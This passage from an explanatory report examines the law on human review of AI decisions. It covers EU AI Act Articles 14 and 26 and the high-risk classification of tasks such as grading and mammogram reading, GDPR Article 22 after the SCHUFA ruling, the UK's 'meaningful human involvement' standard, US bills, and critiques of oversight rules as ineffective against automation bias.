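5. Overrides, referrals to a senior colleague and near misses, with evidence of whether each override was right and whether it changed the outcome.
6. Harm discovered later, with its severity, the time it took to surface and the signed decision behind it.
7. Every change to a threshold, workload target or safeguard, including who switched off a test and what it had been finding.

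## What general law requires of a human reviewer

Organisations can run seeded tests and blind second reviews voluntarily, but most will probably put more effort into what the law requires. Separate rules govern doctors who refuse insurance cover, lawyers who sign filings and banks that rely on models. The EU's AI Act, European data protection law and a growing number of US state laws apply more widely.

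### The EU's duty of human oversight

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts most of its duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. The current wording of its oversight rule is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

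- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect anomalies;
- "remain aware" of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or override it in any particular case;
- stop the system safely.

The deployer (the organisation that uses the system) has a separate duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

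Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only one it names. It doesn't mention anchoring, as when a teacher distrusts an AI's mark but still gives one close to it.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The Act does not require two people to check an AI's reading of a mammogram or its mark on an exam.

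### Which tasks are high-risk

A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product that needs outside assessment before sale, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its intended use is listed in Annex III of the Act.

| Task | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Reading mammograms | Yes, if the software is a medical device that needs outside assessment |
| Drafting clinical notes | Depends on the same test |
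| Refusing health cover | Yes for public bodies deciding who is eligible for healthcare; for private insurers, the list mentions only risk assessment and pricing |
| Drafting court filings, sorting documents | No for lawyers |
| Researching or applying the law for a judge | Yes |
| Detecting payment fraud | No, under an exception to the entry on credit scoring |
| Clearing a bank's money-laundering alerts | Not on the list |
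| Grading | Yes |
| Detecting AI-written coursework | Probably not |

Treating judges and lawyers differently is reasonable, because a judge's order can take effect before anyone outside the court has checked it. But the category depends on intended use, so it clearly covers a research tool sold to courts but less clearly covers a general chatbot that a clerk uses.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret the list. The guidelines won't be binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard considers them a strong indication of the Commission's likely approach. In the Commission's examples, a system that proposes grades that count towards a final evaluation is high-risk, so a teacher's approval of the grades doesn't exempt it. A tool that only gives students feedback on their pronunciation isn't high-risk. A tool that gives feedback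 on essay drafts probably isn't either, provided teachers don't use the feedback to set grades.

Systems on the list can avoid being classed as high-risk if they do only a narrow or preparatory task, or check work that a person has already finished. One of the Commission's examples is a system that flags inconsistencies in marks teachers have already given. This resembles the use of AI that England's exam regulator favours, and the exemption would give schools a reason to choose it. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile students.

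Another example is harder to defend. During an online test, a supervisor suspects a student of cheating and asks an AI to confirm or deny it. The draft exempts the system because it treats this as improving a completed human activity. But the supervisor has only a suspicion, and the AI's report could turn it into an accusation. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise these exemptions for ignoring automation bias, and point out that providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. Providers must document that assessment, though, and authorities can ask to see it.

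Software that checks coursework for plagiarism is also outside the category, because it doesn't monitor students during a test. The same reasoning seems to exclude AI-writing detectors, although a wrong finding of misconduct can do a student more harm than a wrong mark.

### When the duties start

The main high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, which include medical devices, according to National Law Review. So as of December 2026, no school or hospital has to comply with Article 14.

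Some may have much longer to comply, because a system on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A private school could keep using an exempt grading tool indefinitely, though replacing the language model inside it might well count as a significant change.

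The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) could also change how the AI Act applies to medical devices, because it would amend the list of product laws that determines this. The 2026 regulation has already moved machinery to a part of that list where most of the Act's duties don't apply directly.

The amendments also weakened a duty that is not limited to high-risk systems and so covers law firms and fraud teams. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They must now "take measures to support" that understanding, but do not have to guarantee any particular level.

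### Why awareness of bias is hard to enforce

Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that Article 14 places the duty to address automation bias only on the provider. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but automation bias also depends on workload, training and working conditions, which the deployer controls. They argue that Article 26, which doesn't mention automation bias, should therefore require deployers to address it too.

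A provider may also decide that a notice about automation bias is enough, though the trial with trained physicians in Pakistan suggests it isn't. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the word "effectively" requires measures that work, but a regulator would still have to prove that a provider's measures had failed.

One bad decision rarely proves bias. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 80% of errors and a biased one catches 40%. The biased reviewer is three times as likely to miss a given error, but the careful one still misses one in five. If both reviewed ten wrong outputs, the biased reviewer would be about 46 times as likely to miss six of them. The regulator would need to know which ten outputs were wrong, and organisations seldom know this unless they plant errors or commission a second review.

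Some decisions, such as an essay mark or a judge's ruling, have no agreed right answer to compare them with. In such cases, Laux and Ruschemeier expect regulators to rely on expert witnesses, who could look at the training materials and how quickly people approved decisions. Like any log of review times, this evidence would reveal only the worst cases.

The Act's focus on automation bias may also lead reviewers to reject more correct outputs, because a provider worried about liability could add too many warnings to its product. The harm from those false overrides would fall on the deployer and the people affected. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may reflect a choice to tolerate human errors more readily than errors that shift decisions to machines.

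### Scores that decide the outcome

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 allows them only with safeguards, and only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation might try to avoid these limits by having an employee approve each decision.

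The Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left unprotected, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency would claim that it hadn't decided anything.

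Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still make a decision that counts as automated under the GDPR, even if its reviewer has real power to decide. The same reasoning might apply to a company that sells AI-writing detectors if a university punished nearly every student the company's software flagged.

The ruling set no percentage of decisions that must follow the score before a bank "draws strongly" on it. Even if nearly all decisions followed the score, that wouldn't prove that staff approve them unread, since the scores may be good.

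The GDPR may change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported that proposed amendments to the GDPR were still being negotiated when the AI Act's new dates became law.

### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22. The new rules generally allow significant automated decisions, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, so it should still count as solely automated if an employee clicks "approve" without considering the case.

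The law leaves "meaningful" largely undefined. The most detailed guidance is *Human review*, an audit toolkit from the data protection regulator, the ICO, though parts of it still cite the old Article 22. Under the toolkit, reviewers should have manageable caseloads, influence with senior managers and enough independence to challenge decisions. Organisations should log every override and the reason for it, and have controls to stop reviewers from introducing errors that the AI would not have made. Few other rules cover such errors.

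In its toolkit, the ICO asks for a test plan with a sample size and target accuracy rates, but these mainly concern the AI's accuracy. It lists a test of the reviewers as an option to consider. In this test, which the ICO calls "mystery shopping", someone deliberately supplies misleading information to check that the reviewer's input is meaningful. This is close to a seeded error, but an organisation can meet the ICO's stated expectations without it.

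### Human decision-makers in US law

Khan sorts US laws and bills on human review into four groups, according to how much they ask of the person. The examples show their status in August 2026:

| Approach | Example | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|---|
| Simple review | Virginia law on criminal justice | Some "human involvement" in critical decisions |
| Power to override | Federal bill on healthcare | Health workers may reject software's output in the patient's interest |
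| Independent evaluation | California bill on employment | The reviewer must gather their own evidence about the worker |
| Reserved tasks | Illinois bill on nursing | AI may not perform nursing assessments or write care plans |

Many of the stronger proposals had not yet become law. Kentucky's 2025 public-sector law bases review on the level of risk. Some bills waive the duty to disclose AI use once a person has reviewed the document, which encourages cursory review. Rhode Island has gone further by banning AI from replacing therapists, while letting it support their work.

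Independent evaluation looks the most promising of the four for catching errors, because gathering evidence can reveal a problem, while a right to override helps only a reviewer who has already noticed one. A 2026 Washington bill would bar schools from disciplining students on the basis of an algorithm's score without an independent investigation. A similar rule for universities would have ruled out several of the misconduct findings based mainly on a detector. Independent investigations would also take more staff time, so schools might pursue fewer cases.

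### Whether oversight rules do more harm than good

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people can't do what the policies expect of them. He argues that such rules can make matters worse by legitimising flawed tools, because an agency can point to the reviewer instead of showing that the tool is fit for use. When the tool fails, the reviewer may also take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish, whom Khan cites, calls a worker in this position a "moral crumple zone". IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes another researcher, Johannes Walter, as saying that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

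Defenders of human review answer that it has value even when reviewers catch only a modest share of errors. They say it makes a named person accountable for the decision and gives anyone who thinks the decision is wrong a human being to appeal to. Unions and professional associations also argue for the power to override on the grounds that the reviewer may know things the software doesn't.

The argument from context has good support. Radiologists in the Swedish trial recalled women because of symptoms the women had reported, and the teacher in Lowell recognised wrong scores because she knew her pupils. The argument from accountability is weaker when reviewers have no time to reach a different decision, because it is then unfair to blame them. The argument from appeal supports a right to challenge decisions afterwards, which doesn't require a reviewer to sign off every case. However, the insurance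 figures show that most people never appeal.

Whether Green is right about legitimacy depends on what would happen without the rule. If lawmakers would otherwise demand evidence that a tool works, requiring a reviewer instead is a poor substitute. If the tool would otherwise run unchecked, even weak review may be an improvement, so long as reviewers remove more harm than they add. Green proposes instead that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve it. Requiring public approval would be excessive for a clinic choosing an AI scribe, but it would still be reasonable to ask the clinic for that evidence.

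### Whether the law requires proof

None of these laws requires an organisation to prove that its reviewers catch errors or sets a minimum catch rate. The AI Act comes closest by requiring effective oversight, but providers have to document only the expected accuracy of the system, not that of the people overseeing it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but expect lawmakers to be reluctant to accept the cost. They propose that technical standards at least refer to the latest research on how people work with AI.

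Cost is a fair objection to testing every system, but a weaker one for large hospitals, exam boards and others that handle thousands of similar cases. EU law already attaches consequences to reviewers' test results in airport security. The amended AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, which could recommend similar tests for people who review high-risk AI.
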